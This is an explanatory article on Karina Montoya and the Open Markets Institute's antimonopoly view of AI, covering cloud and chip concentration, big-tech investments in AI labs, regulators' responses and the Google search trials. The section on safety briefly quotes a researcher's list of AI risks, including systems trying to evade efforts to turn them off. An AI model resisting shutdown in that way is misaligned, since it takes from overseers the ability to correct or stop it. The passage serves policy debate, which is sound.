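# Karina Montoya on AI monopoly power and the public interest

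## Karina Montoya and the antimonopoly view of AI risk

Karina Montoya is a Peruvian business journalist who researches competition, media and artificial intelligence at the Open Markets Institute, a non-profit based in Washington and Brussels that argues for limits on concentrated corporate power. In November 2023, she, Barry Lynn and Max von Thun published *AI in the Public Interest*, an institute report arguing that a handful of technology companies were already in a position to control AI and that governments should use competition law to stop them. Montoya and her co-authors start from the question of who owns AI, while many other people who worry about the technology fear that a system will escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

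### From Lima business pages to the Open Markets Institute

Montoya graduated in communications and journalism from the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru in 2013. According to her Tech Policy Press profile, she covered infrastructure, banking, telecoms and technology for Peruvian publications including the newspaper Gestión, the business weekly Semana Económica and Somos. In the United States, she earned a master's in journalism from Columbia University in 2019 and interned at Bloomberg News, where, according to Talking Biz News, she reported on Latin American bonds and currencies. She later wrote for IDB Invest, part of the Inter-American Development Bank.

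The Open Markets Institute hired Montoya as a reporter and research associate. She became a senior reporter and is now programme manager of its media centre, where she handles fundraising and events as well as research. The institute still uses both titles for her.

Lynn runs the institute, which founded the centre in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty. The Knight Foundation, a large American funder of journalism, provided a three-year grant to start it, according to the institute's page on the centre. The centre first focused on how an independent press could fund itself. In 2026 the institute renamed it the Center for Media and Digital Governance. Courtney Radsch, its director, said in the institute's notice of the new name that the original threat was platforms capturing journalism's revenue and audiences, and that the threat now "runs through every layer of the stack", from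 cloud computing to satellites. Montoya came to AI in a similar way, because she was already writing about Google and Amazon when they became AI companies.

The solo pieces listed under her name by the Open Markets Institute and Project Syndicate cover subjects such as Google's court cases, YouTube's television business and Netflix's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery. None is about AI safety, so the view of AI risk described below is attributed to the 2023 report's three authors jointly, or to named colleagues.

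### What antitrust law forbids

*Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) sets out the three statutes on which American competition law rests: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. The Clayton Act bars mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, though having a monopoly is lawful. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a company breaks the law if it has monopoly power and got or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A search engine can therefore lawfully win all its users with better results, but it may break the law if it pays to keep rivals off people's phones.

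In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson applies this to AI through two ideas, input foreclosure and customer foreclosure. In input foreclosure, a company that controls something its rivals need, such as chips or cloud computing, can withhold it or make it worse. In customer foreclosure, a company that controls access to customers, such as through an operating system, can keep rivals' products away from them. Slawson worries that companies that already dominate these input and distribution markets will win in AI, whatever the quality of their models.

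Lawyers disagree much more about what counts as harm. Since the late 1970s American courts have mostly applied a consumer-welfare test, under which conduct is harmful if it leaves buyers worse off through higher prices, lower output, or poorer quality and innovation. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, made the best-known case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Advocates of the antimonopoly approach think the law should limit concentrated private power as such. Lina Khan, who had worked for Lynn and later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the standard modern statement of this view in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). She argued that a company can keep prices low for years while it gains a hold over the sellers who depend on it, and that a test built around prices will miss this. Defenders of the consumer-welfare test reply that it gives judges something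 to measure, and that a judge told to protect democracy and small business as well must decide case by case which goal matters more. Antimonopoly advocates usually respond by proposing plainer rules, written in advance, that leave less to the judge.

Amazon's hold over its sellers makes it a gatekeeper, meaning a company that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. Courts and regulators can respond to a gatekeeper with structural or behavioural remedies. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually by forcing the sale of a business. A behavioural remedy sets rules for the company's conduct, for example that it must treat its rivals' products like its own. Conduct rules are less disruptive than a forced sale and easier to undo, but someone has to enforce them for years while the company still has a reason to evade them. Montoya has favoured structural remedies in her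 writing on Google's advertising business. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the academic case for applying the antimonopoly tradition to AI, and note how little the debate that followed ChatGPT dealt with market structure.

### Power first

Lynn, von Thun and Montoya aim to connect the debates about generative AI and digital monopolies, which had mostly been kept separate. The harms they list are misinformation, the decline of news, unpaid creative work, the exploitation of workers, surveillance advertising, and the fragility of depending on very few suppliers. They argue that nobody can understand or fix these harms without first looking at the existing power of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Because regulators have limited resources, the three want them to rank their goals, put threats to liberty and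 democratic institutions first, and use existing law before writing new law.

The institute later put the thesis more bluntly in *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short*, a response to a US Senate plan, writing that "AI as we experience it today is a function of monopoly power".

This is a causal claim, and it fits some of the listed harms better than others. A publisher that cannot refuse Google's terms lacks bargaining power, and more competition would plausibly help. Disinformation is less obviously a product of monopoly, because twenty small AI companies could generate as much of it as three large ones and might be harder to supervise.

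The institute presented the report in November 2023 at a conference it held with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. One panel, "Industry Narratives to Avoid", included the Columbia law professor Tim Wu. According to the institute's *Our First Event on AI Brought Together Policy Experts, Journalists, Creators*, the panellists urged policymakers to make AI safer for the public now instead of dwelling on far-off "Terminator scenarios". Montoya discussed the FTC's lawsuit against Amazon on a different panel. In a Guardian article the same month, *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, von Thun and a co-author criticised the British government's AI summit for favouring big technology companies over civil society and for "fixating on far-fetched existential risks".

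Some critics who call existential risk a distraction mean only that attention is scarce. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) made this argument about a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that several AI company leaders had signed, while allowing that the risk might be real. Other critics see a deliberate industry strategy. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, and that by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the language of an open letter about it. This is good evidence that the vocabulary changed but weak evidence that the industry planned the change, since Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell were warning about AI that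 outsmarts people in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. If that topic had been crowding out competition policy, the shift should have left more room for it. But AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a deregulatory turn instead, in which support for guardrails of any kind fell away. Politics changed in other ways over those two years, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that talk of extinction was never the main obstacle to antimonopoly policy.

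### The safety framing in its own terms

Hawking, Tegmark and Russell distinguished the two views quite well in that 2014 warning. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". For safety researchers, whether AI can be controlled is a separate question from who controls it, because a government laboratory or a company with two per cent of the market could build a system that its engineers cannot correct.

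The dangers they name are roughly loss of control and misuse, and both grow with a system's capabilities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treat loss of control as a matter of degree and as a national security threat that officials can prepare for now. Jan Brauner, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Oxford, lists AI systems that hack essential infrastructure, manipulate politics at scale, or try "to outsmart us and evade our efforts to turn them off". On misuse, *Keep The Future Human* warns of systems that give terrorists and rogue states expert help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

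Radsch objected at the 2023 conference that people who talk about AI risk have "a narrow conception" of it that leaves out labour. She has a point that labour gets too little emphasis, but a list of harms that leaves out loss of control is also narrow. Restructuring Google or Microsoft would not by itself make any model easier to control.

### Does competition feed a race?

If the antimonopoly programme works and many more companies can afford to build powerful models, a safety researcher could reasonably see this as bad news. Brauner complains that developers already keep pushing capabilities further, with safety as an afterthought. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says that market incentives and geopolitical rivalry encourage superficial shortcuts on safety.

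The institute's own case for competition strengthens this worry. In March 2025 the Open Markets Institute told the White House that dominant technology companies innovate less than start-ups, and that their acquisitions and partnerships hold outsiders back. If that's right, ending their dominance should speed up AI development. The institute sees this as a benefit, but it is a drawback for anyone who thinks safety work is already behind.

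The race objection seems strong against giving every developer equal access to cloud computing, which would make it cheaper to enter the race, but weak against most of the other proposals. Strict copyright enforcement would make training more expensive for everybody. Blocking the giants' investments in AI start-ups might slow frontier development, since those investments pay for much of the computing. Concentration has also done little to prevent a race so far, since the present one is among a few very rich companies. The institute also told the White House that having fewer firms can create single points of failure, which is itself a safety argument against concentration.

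### Do safety rules protect the giants?

The opposite worry is that safety regulation entrenches incumbents. Testing, audits and paperwork cost a large company a small share of its revenue but may put a small one out of business. Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, told the 2023 conference to watch for companies that in effect welcome any regulation except antitrust, according to the institute's conference page, *AI and the Public Interest*.

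The companies' later behaviour complicates this. AI Now recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. It treats the reversal as proof of insincerity, which it may be, but a company that expects safety rules to shut out its rivals has little reason to fight them. The simplest reading is that large developers oppose most specific regulations even though they favour regulation in general.

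How a rule is drafted also affects competition. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups escape most of the burden. Restrictions on access are harder to reconcile with competition, because they would protect those who already have access. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some risks are a reason to limit frontier models to governments or trusted parties and to restrict the spread of research.

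### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If a race between AI developers is the problem, the obvious solution is for them to agree to slow down, but antitrust law directly impedes this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product is close to the textbook case. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

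On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

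The subscribers have to show an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint needs facts that suggest competitors agreed to act alike; similar conduct alone isn't enough. Public statements by several executives that they would like everyone to slow down look, on their face, more like parallel opinion than an agreement. Private talks about release dates would look more like an agreement, which is presumably why Amodei wanted a waiver.

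The US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question it had asked them in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies that sharing test results or reports of dangerous behaviour is acceptable, without allowing them to decide together how fast to develop AI. An antimonopolist should welcome that distinction, because even a well-meant pact among the largest developers would leave a few private companies setting the pace of the technology, and antimonopolists would want a public authority to set it.

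### Where the two views meet

Many people concerned with AI safety also fear concentrated power. The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI may centralise power "on unprecedented scales" among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, nearly the same groups that an antimonopolist would list. *Keep The Future Human* includes among its dangers a runaway "hyper-capitalism" of companies effectively run by AI. The institute's current programme, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, counts Anthropic and OpenAI among the powerful corporations leading the change, alongside the older giants.

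They also disagree about what to do. The Centre for Future Generations sees open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a way to prevent power from concentrating, but only if society has strong defences against misuse. The 2023 report relies more on regulated access. It proposes running cloud computing as a public utility and banning gatekeepers from discriminating between customers. A ban without exceptions would conflict with the safety practice of giving a dangerous model only to vetted users. The institute's favourite precedent suggests a solution, since railways had to serve all customers but could still refuse dangerous freight. Someone other than the AI company would then need the authority and technical staff to decide which models are dangerous.

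## The 2023 report on who controls AI, and what has happened since

Lynn, von Thun and Montoya published *AI in the Public Interest* on 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They examine the AI supply chain, which includes the chips, cloud computing, data and models an AI product needs and the platforms that bring it to users. They argue that whoever controls the scarce parts of this chain can decide who else gets to build AI, and on what terms.

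### Chips, cloud, data and distribution

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. *The AI Supply Chain* (Iyer 2023) quotes the report's finding that Nvidia had a "near monopoly designing chips used to train large-scale AI models". During a shortage, Nvidia can decide which customers have to wait. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, had 90% of its market.

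Most developers rent their chips from a cloud provider. The three authors wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft controlled over two-thirds of a $600 billion cloud market, which seems to combine two different measures. The roughly $600 billion spent in 2023 included software sold over the internet, such as email and accounting programs, while the two-thirds share applies to the much smaller market for rented computing. That share has barely changed. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%.

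The big tech companies get their data and distribution mostly from products they built for other reasons. A company with a search engine or a video site collects material from its users that a start-up can't buy. It can also put an AI assistant in front of a billion people by updating software they already have. In November 2026, Colville counted 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that their assistants can draw on (*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, 2026).

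The report's main concern is companies that hold several layers at once. A cloud provider with its own model can give its own engineers first access to scarce chips and charge rival developers more. It can also see which customers are growing fast. According to *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business* (Price, 2023), the report argues that control of this "upstream" infrastructure lets the giants identify and suppress potential rivals. Google was the clearest case in 2023, since it designed chips, ran a cloud, trained models and owned both Android and the leading search engine. Amazon and Microsoft were weaker in models and made up for it by investing in AI labs.

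Vipra and Korinek (2023) offer another explanation for why so few companies build the best models. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, they argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $10 a year per user to run. One company with a billion users would spend $20 per user in the first year. If two companies each trained such a model and split the users evenly, they would spend $30 per user. On this view, antitrust enforcement can't produce a dozen frontier developers, and breaking up a leading one would mean paying for the training twice.

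Vipra and Korinek still want regulators to stop model makers from extending their power into the businesses that use the models, and to hold the leading developers to utility-style rules on access, quality and safety. Lynn, von Thun and Montoya could accept most of that. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the model layer can ever have many competitors.

Three years later, the single-winner version looks wrong. Training has become far more expensive, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all still at the frontier. One likely reason is that running the models is expensive too. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes training, so it doesn't isolate the cost of an extra customer, but growth in this business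 is plainly not close to free. A market of three or four leaders, which Vipra and Korinek also allowed for, fits the evidence better.

### What the authors expected to go wrong

Besides misinformation and the decline of news, Price describes harms that extend what the platforms already do. Companies that profit from screen time could use AI to tailor content and make it more addictive, and owners of app stores and marketplaces could charge sellers higher fees. The authors also expected closer surveillance of employees and large amounts of inaccurate machine-written text.

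Of the harms listed in the 2023 report, fragility follows most directly from concentration. On 20 October 2025, for example, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services that had little in common except their cloud provider.

### How Microsoft's money came back from OpenAI

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI shows why the authors objected to the giants' investments in AI labs. Microsoft first invested in 2019. In early 2023 it promised about $10 billion more, much of it as cloud credits, according to an opinion article in The Hill. These credits work like vouchers for Microsoft's own computers, so they cost Microsoft less than their face value. In return, OpenAI agreed to run its AI only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and gave Microsoft certain rights to its intellectual property.

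*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the later sums from Microsoft's filings. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid in $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026. In the twelve months to that date, it received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, about twice what it had paid in. OpenAI has also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, which it put at roughly 27% in October 2025.

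An antimonopolist would object to this because other cloud providers couldn't bid for the industry's most important customer, and other labs faced a rival with privileged access to computing. OpenAI might have grown into a challenger to Microsoft, but instead became a source of Microsoft's revenue.

The obvious defence of the deal is that OpenAI needed more computing than it could pay for, and Microsoft took a risk on a laboratory with no product. The exclusivity was also temporary. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could offer its models on other platforms. By late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) was describing a further revision. These changes, which no regulator ordered, count against the idea that such deals lock a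 lab in permanently, although OpenAI's new partner, Amazon, is another of the same three cloud companies.

### The eight proposals

The report proposes eight immediate actions. The first is to reverse the mergers, investments and partnerships that gatekeepers use to try to control AI, and to block new ones. The other main proposals deal with the layers of the supply chain.

Gatekeepers would have to stop discriminating between customers of their essential services. For example, a cloud company would have to offer a rival lab the same chips, price and waiting time as its own model team. This is hard to enforce from outside, because a company can set any internal price for its own engineers, and someone still has to decide who goes first when chips are short.

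That difficulty helps explain why the report also calls for the cloud to be separated from the largest platforms and regulated as a public utility. If Azure belonged to a company with no model or office software to promote, its owner would have little reason to favour anyone. The proposal covers ownership as well as control, so it is a structural remedy that would require Amazon and Microsoft to give up their cloud businesses.

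A break-up on this scale would have drawbacks. Google designs its chips alongside the models that run on them, and two separate companies would have to coordinate that work by contract. Investment might also fall. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, mostly for its cloud and generative AI, and few utilities with regulated returns would risk that much. The investment objection is weaker for Amazon than for Google, since Amazon's cloud earns most of the company's operating profit and could plausibly stand alone, while Google's data centres also run Search and YouTube. The EU has taken a milder approach with its Data Act, which took effect in September 2025. It requires cloud providers to help customers switch and abolishes switching fees from January 2027. A regulator could see whether that works before ordering a sale.

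The data proposal rests on the claim that whatever a platform collects while providing an essential service is public in nature. A public body would decide who may use the data and for what. Access could be very valuable to a start-up without a search engine. But search histories are among the most private records people produce, and sharing them with more companies creates more places for them to leak. That risk would make another of the eight actions, closer cooperation between competition and privacy enforcers, very important.

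The report also calls for strict copyright enforcement against gatekeepers, so that large platforms can't take creative work without permission. In Price's summary, the remaining two recommendations are for governments to examine whether the giants' size is a security risk, and to protect workers and contractors from deception and exploitation online.

Some of these ideas have support well outside the antimonopoly movement. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends more competition among computing providers and open distribution for AI products, partly because its authors fear that the United States will otherwise fall behind China.

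### What the regulators did

The FTC used its compulsory powers to study three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. Its staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. They found that the cloud companies had obtained substantial equity or revenue-sharing rights, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. They also confirmed from the contracts that the labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' clouds, the circular flow of money that critics had described.

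The FTC staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information about AI development. Mathew reported in *Microsoft-OpenAI partnership raises antitrust concerns, FTC says* that the staff also worried that Microsoft could extend its cloud dominance into AI. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, dissented from part of the report. The commission has not sued over any of the three partnerships.

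Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, as TechRadar's *Microsoft under the antitrust microscope again as OpenAI partnership gets scrutiny* reported. In March 2025, it decided that it could not open a merger investigation. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved up to actual control, a change that British law required for an investigation. It had already dropped its inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic in 2024, because Amazon's fell below the size thresholds and Google's gave Google too little influence over Anthropic. The CMA never reached the question of whether any of these deals harmed competition, so its decisions were not clearances.

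The same obstacle arose in Brussels, where the European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules. In January 2024 ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argued to the Commission that the struggle over Altman's dismissal strongly suggested Microsoft had "decisive influence" over OpenAI. In the same submission, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2024) warned that smaller AI companies were growing more dependent on the tech giants' infrastructure and money. But the dismissal can also support the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI's board removed its chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which would be unusual if Microsoft controlled the company.

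American law is better suited to these deals, since the Clayton Act covers purchases of part of a company and doesn't require control. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought some thirty years before the government sued. Du Pont sold General Motors paint and fabric, and the stake helped it keep the business. A cloud company that owns part of its largest customer is in a similar position, so a future FTC that wanted to reverse one of these investments would have a precedent. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would be harder to challenge, because its $8 billion of notes are converting into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

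By the end of 2026, no authority had made a tech giant give up a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the US Justice Department had dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments. European governments had not introduced new rules either. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars designated gatekeepers from favouring their own services, but according to Brookings, the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, points out that the act does not cover a standalone AI company whose product fits none of its listed categories. OpenAI can therefore avoid duties that Google has to meet.

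### Who has the upper hand in late 2026

The 2023 report predicted that the giants would control AI, but two of the three leading developers barely had a business in 2021. France's competition authority found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the market for AI agents, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). That market is very concentrated, but Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are not leading it, despite their clouds and customers. Chinese developers release open-weight models that are only some months behind the best, despite American limits on chip exports. Control of the upstream layers has evidently not been enough to decide who builds good models.

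Microsoft and OpenAI also depend on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. 陆 estimates that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the previous financial year. Relying so heavily on one customer makes it hard for Microsoft to threaten to cut OpenAI off.

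On paper, Anthropic is further from outside control. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and it has about $131 billion in hand.

But a lab can govern itself and still have very little freedom. In its amended filing of November 2026, Anthropic committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Sean. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Microsoft's contract is also hard to cancel unless Microsoft fails to deliver. These sums are about 31% of all the computing and infrastructure Anthropic has signed up for, so it has other suppliers. Google is due to provide $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on its own chips beyond the minimum, which suggests that the main way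 to reduce dependence on Nvidia is to rely more on a cloud giant.

The investors also own parts of competing labs. Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at a mid-to-high-teens percentage, worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion in June, and Amazon is also investing in OpenAI. Microsoft has stakes in both labs. When one lab takes customers from the other, an investor in both gains less than an investor in only the winning lab. The size of these stakes and Amazon's lack of voting rights don't remove that problem.

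So far the 2023 report looks more right about dependence than about control. The tech giants have not chosen which AI companies win, but they have arranged for most of the winners to pay them. They could gain more control if demand falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave while its cloud commitments stay fixed. A lab that couldn't meet its minimum payments would have to renegotiate with companies that are also its suppliers, shareholders and competitors, and they could then ask for influence they mostly lack today.

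### From models to agents

The institute has since applied the argument to more of the industry, mostly in reports credited to Montoya's colleagues. In 2024 it published *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as a guide for governments on using competition policy to keep AI open. *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), by von Thun and Claire Lavin, develops the utility proposal by treating the cloud as one integrated system, comparable to electricity. In *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), however, the institute rejected one form of public control, calling government equity stakes in AI companies unworkable.

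The institute's newest concern is AI agents, which act for their users by shopping, booking or sending messages. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* (June 2026), Sally Hubbard argues that the law should either make agents serve their users or make sure users know when an agent is serving a company. The institute published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* that November. Colville, who presents that report as joint work, fears that one agent could become the only way people shop, read news and deal with government. Its owner could charge merchants high commissions, steer users towards advertisers, and set each person's prices using what it knows about them.

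Six large developers have released personal agents since mid-2026, so no one has this power yet. ICLE sees intense rivalry in AI assistants, citing the rapid pace of new releases. Colville agrees that the dangers are smaller if people can easily change agents, so it is important to monitor how easily they can switch. Fideres, an economic consultancy, argues that businesses are tied less to a model than to what they build around it, such as automated workflows, connections to other software and staff training. Families could become similarly tied to an agent that has spent two years learning their habits and holds their account passwords. Rules that let users take that history to a competitor would be much easier to write now than after most people have settled on one agent.

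## The Google search and advertising cases, 2023 to 2026

Two federal judges have ruled that Google broke the Sherman Act, one over search and the other over ad tech, the software that sells advertising space on websites by automated auction. Both refused to break the company up. The cases come closest to testing in court the 2023 report's claim that power over older digital markets carries over into AI. Montoya covered them mostly for Tech Policy Press. Her employer filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, as her colleague Sandeep Vaheesan (2026) notes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*.

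### Secrecy at the search trial

The search trial opened in Washington in September 2023 before Judge Amit Mehta and lasted nine weeks. On 6 December, Montoya complained in Project Syndicate's *The Google Trial's Dangerous Secrecy* that most of it had been closed to the public. Google had successfully opposed a live audio feed and persuaded Mehta to hear key testimony in private to protect trade secrets. It also objected when the Justice Department posted evidence online, and the material went offline for a week. The full article, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2023), argued that the secrecy hurt coverage both in the United States and abroad. Few foreign outlets could afford to send a reporter to Washington, so coverage in other languages relied on Bloomberg, Reuters and the Associated Press.

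The trial still revealed that Google had paid $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and one of Google's witnesses accidentally disclosed that Apple received 36% of the search advertising revenue from its Safari browser. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, access was also improving by the eighth week, when the public could watch Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testify. Montoya's complaint therefore fits the first half of the trial better than the second. Federal trial courts hardly ever broadcast testimony, so a live feed was always unlikely, but Mehta could have released exhibits sooner.

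### The search verdict and the remedies trial

In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law to protect its monopoly in search, according to the US Department of Justice (2025). Google had paid Apple, Samsung, phone carriers and others to make its search engine the exclusive default. Mehta accepted that Google had originally won its lead lawfully, with a better product.

The Justice Department first asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, among other things. In March 2025, under the new administration, the department and 38 state attorneys general dropped the demand about AI stakes, which would also have barred future investments. The law firm Mintz (2025) called this the first concrete sign that the two administrations differed on AI. In *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds* (2025), Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute called the original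 demand "bold and necessary".

AI still dominated the remedies trial, which began on 21 April 2025. Montoya reported on the opening days in *Analyzing Week One of Google Search's Antitrust Remedies Trial* (2025). Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, testified that ChatGPT needed search technology to answer questions about recent events, and that Google had refused OpenAI access to its search index. OpenAI was building its own index but expected to need several years before it could rely on it entirely. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity, an AI search company, said some phone carriers could not preload Perplexity's product because of their obligations to Google. He said the carriers would not be talking to Perplexity without the trial.

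These witnesses had something to gain. OpenAI and Perplexity both said they would buy Chrome if it were for sale, although Perplexity published a blog post opposing a break-up on the day it testified. Google's own records, which are better evidence, showed that before the 2024 verdict it was preparing contracts that would require phone makers to preinstall Gemini, its AI assistant, just as they had to preinstall Search and Chrome. It had been paying Samsung to preload Gemini since January 2025, and changed its agreements only a week before the remedies trial. Other documents showed that Google had used search data to train the model behind AI Overviews, the AI-written answers it puts above ordinary search results.

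### Montoya and Coniglio on search and AI

Montoya debated the remedies in May 2025 with Joseph Coniglio, who directs antitrust and innovation policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours free markets. Tech Policy Press disclosed both sides' funding in *Taking Stock of the Google Search Remedies Trial* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The Open Markets Institute receives money from foundations including Knight and the Omidyar Network, and ITIF receives it from foundations and from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tech Policy Press itself accepted a donation in 2024 from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine whose chief executive testified at the trial.

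Mehta ruled on 2 September 2025 that Google could keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but that its contracts could no longer be exclusive. Google also had to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies, and supply them with search results. The contract rules cover Gemini too. According to ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup*, Google can't make a deal for distributing Search depend on better placement for Gemini. A technical committee will help supervise these remedies for six years. In December 2025 Mehta settled the detailed terms, which limit default contracts for search and AI apps to one year at a time.

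Montoya had argued that Google's control of search distribution would also give it an advantage in AI. More searches produce more data for improving AI answers, and more revenue lets Google outbid rivals for content. Her example was Reddit, whose posts became unavailable to many other search engines after it signed a deal with Google. The example is imperfect because OpenAI had signed its own agreement with Reddit in May 2024.

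Coniglio replied that AI was already very competitive. OpenAI had won a place in Apple's AI features before Google did, and ChatGPT was growing without government help. He also pointed out that in 2024 Mehta had not treated AI as a constraint on Google's search monopoly; the government might have lost if he had.

Mehta's position had changed by the remedies stage. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote (quoted in Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). He shared Montoya's concern that dominance in search might spread into AI, which was partly why he included Gemini in the remedies. But he agreed with Coniglio that AI was "highly competitive", and he found no evidence that Google's extra user data had made Gemini's answers better than its rivals'.

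That finding is a serious problem for Montoya's argument, since better data was one of the ways search power was supposed to carry over to AI. But it describes the market in mid-2025, when Google was under close legal scrutiny. If Shevelenko was right that carriers were negotiating only because of the trial, the case itself produced some of the competition Mehta saw. Coniglio's Apple example is also less convincing now, because in January 2026 Apple chose Gemini models as the basis for a new version of Siri. This doesn't prove Montoya right, since Apple may simply have preferred Google's technology.

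Coniglio had the better legal argument on Chrome, because Mehta had condemned Google's contracts with other companies, and Chrome was Google's own product. Montoya said Chrome collects data for Google's whole business, not just search, but acknowledged that an antitrust case has to stay within a defined market. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because the government had not shown that Google would have lost its monopoly without the illegal contracts. That test is very hard to meet when a company first became dominant lawfully, because nobody can observe what the search market would have looked like without the contracts. It would be equally hard to meet in a future AI case against a company that started with the best model.

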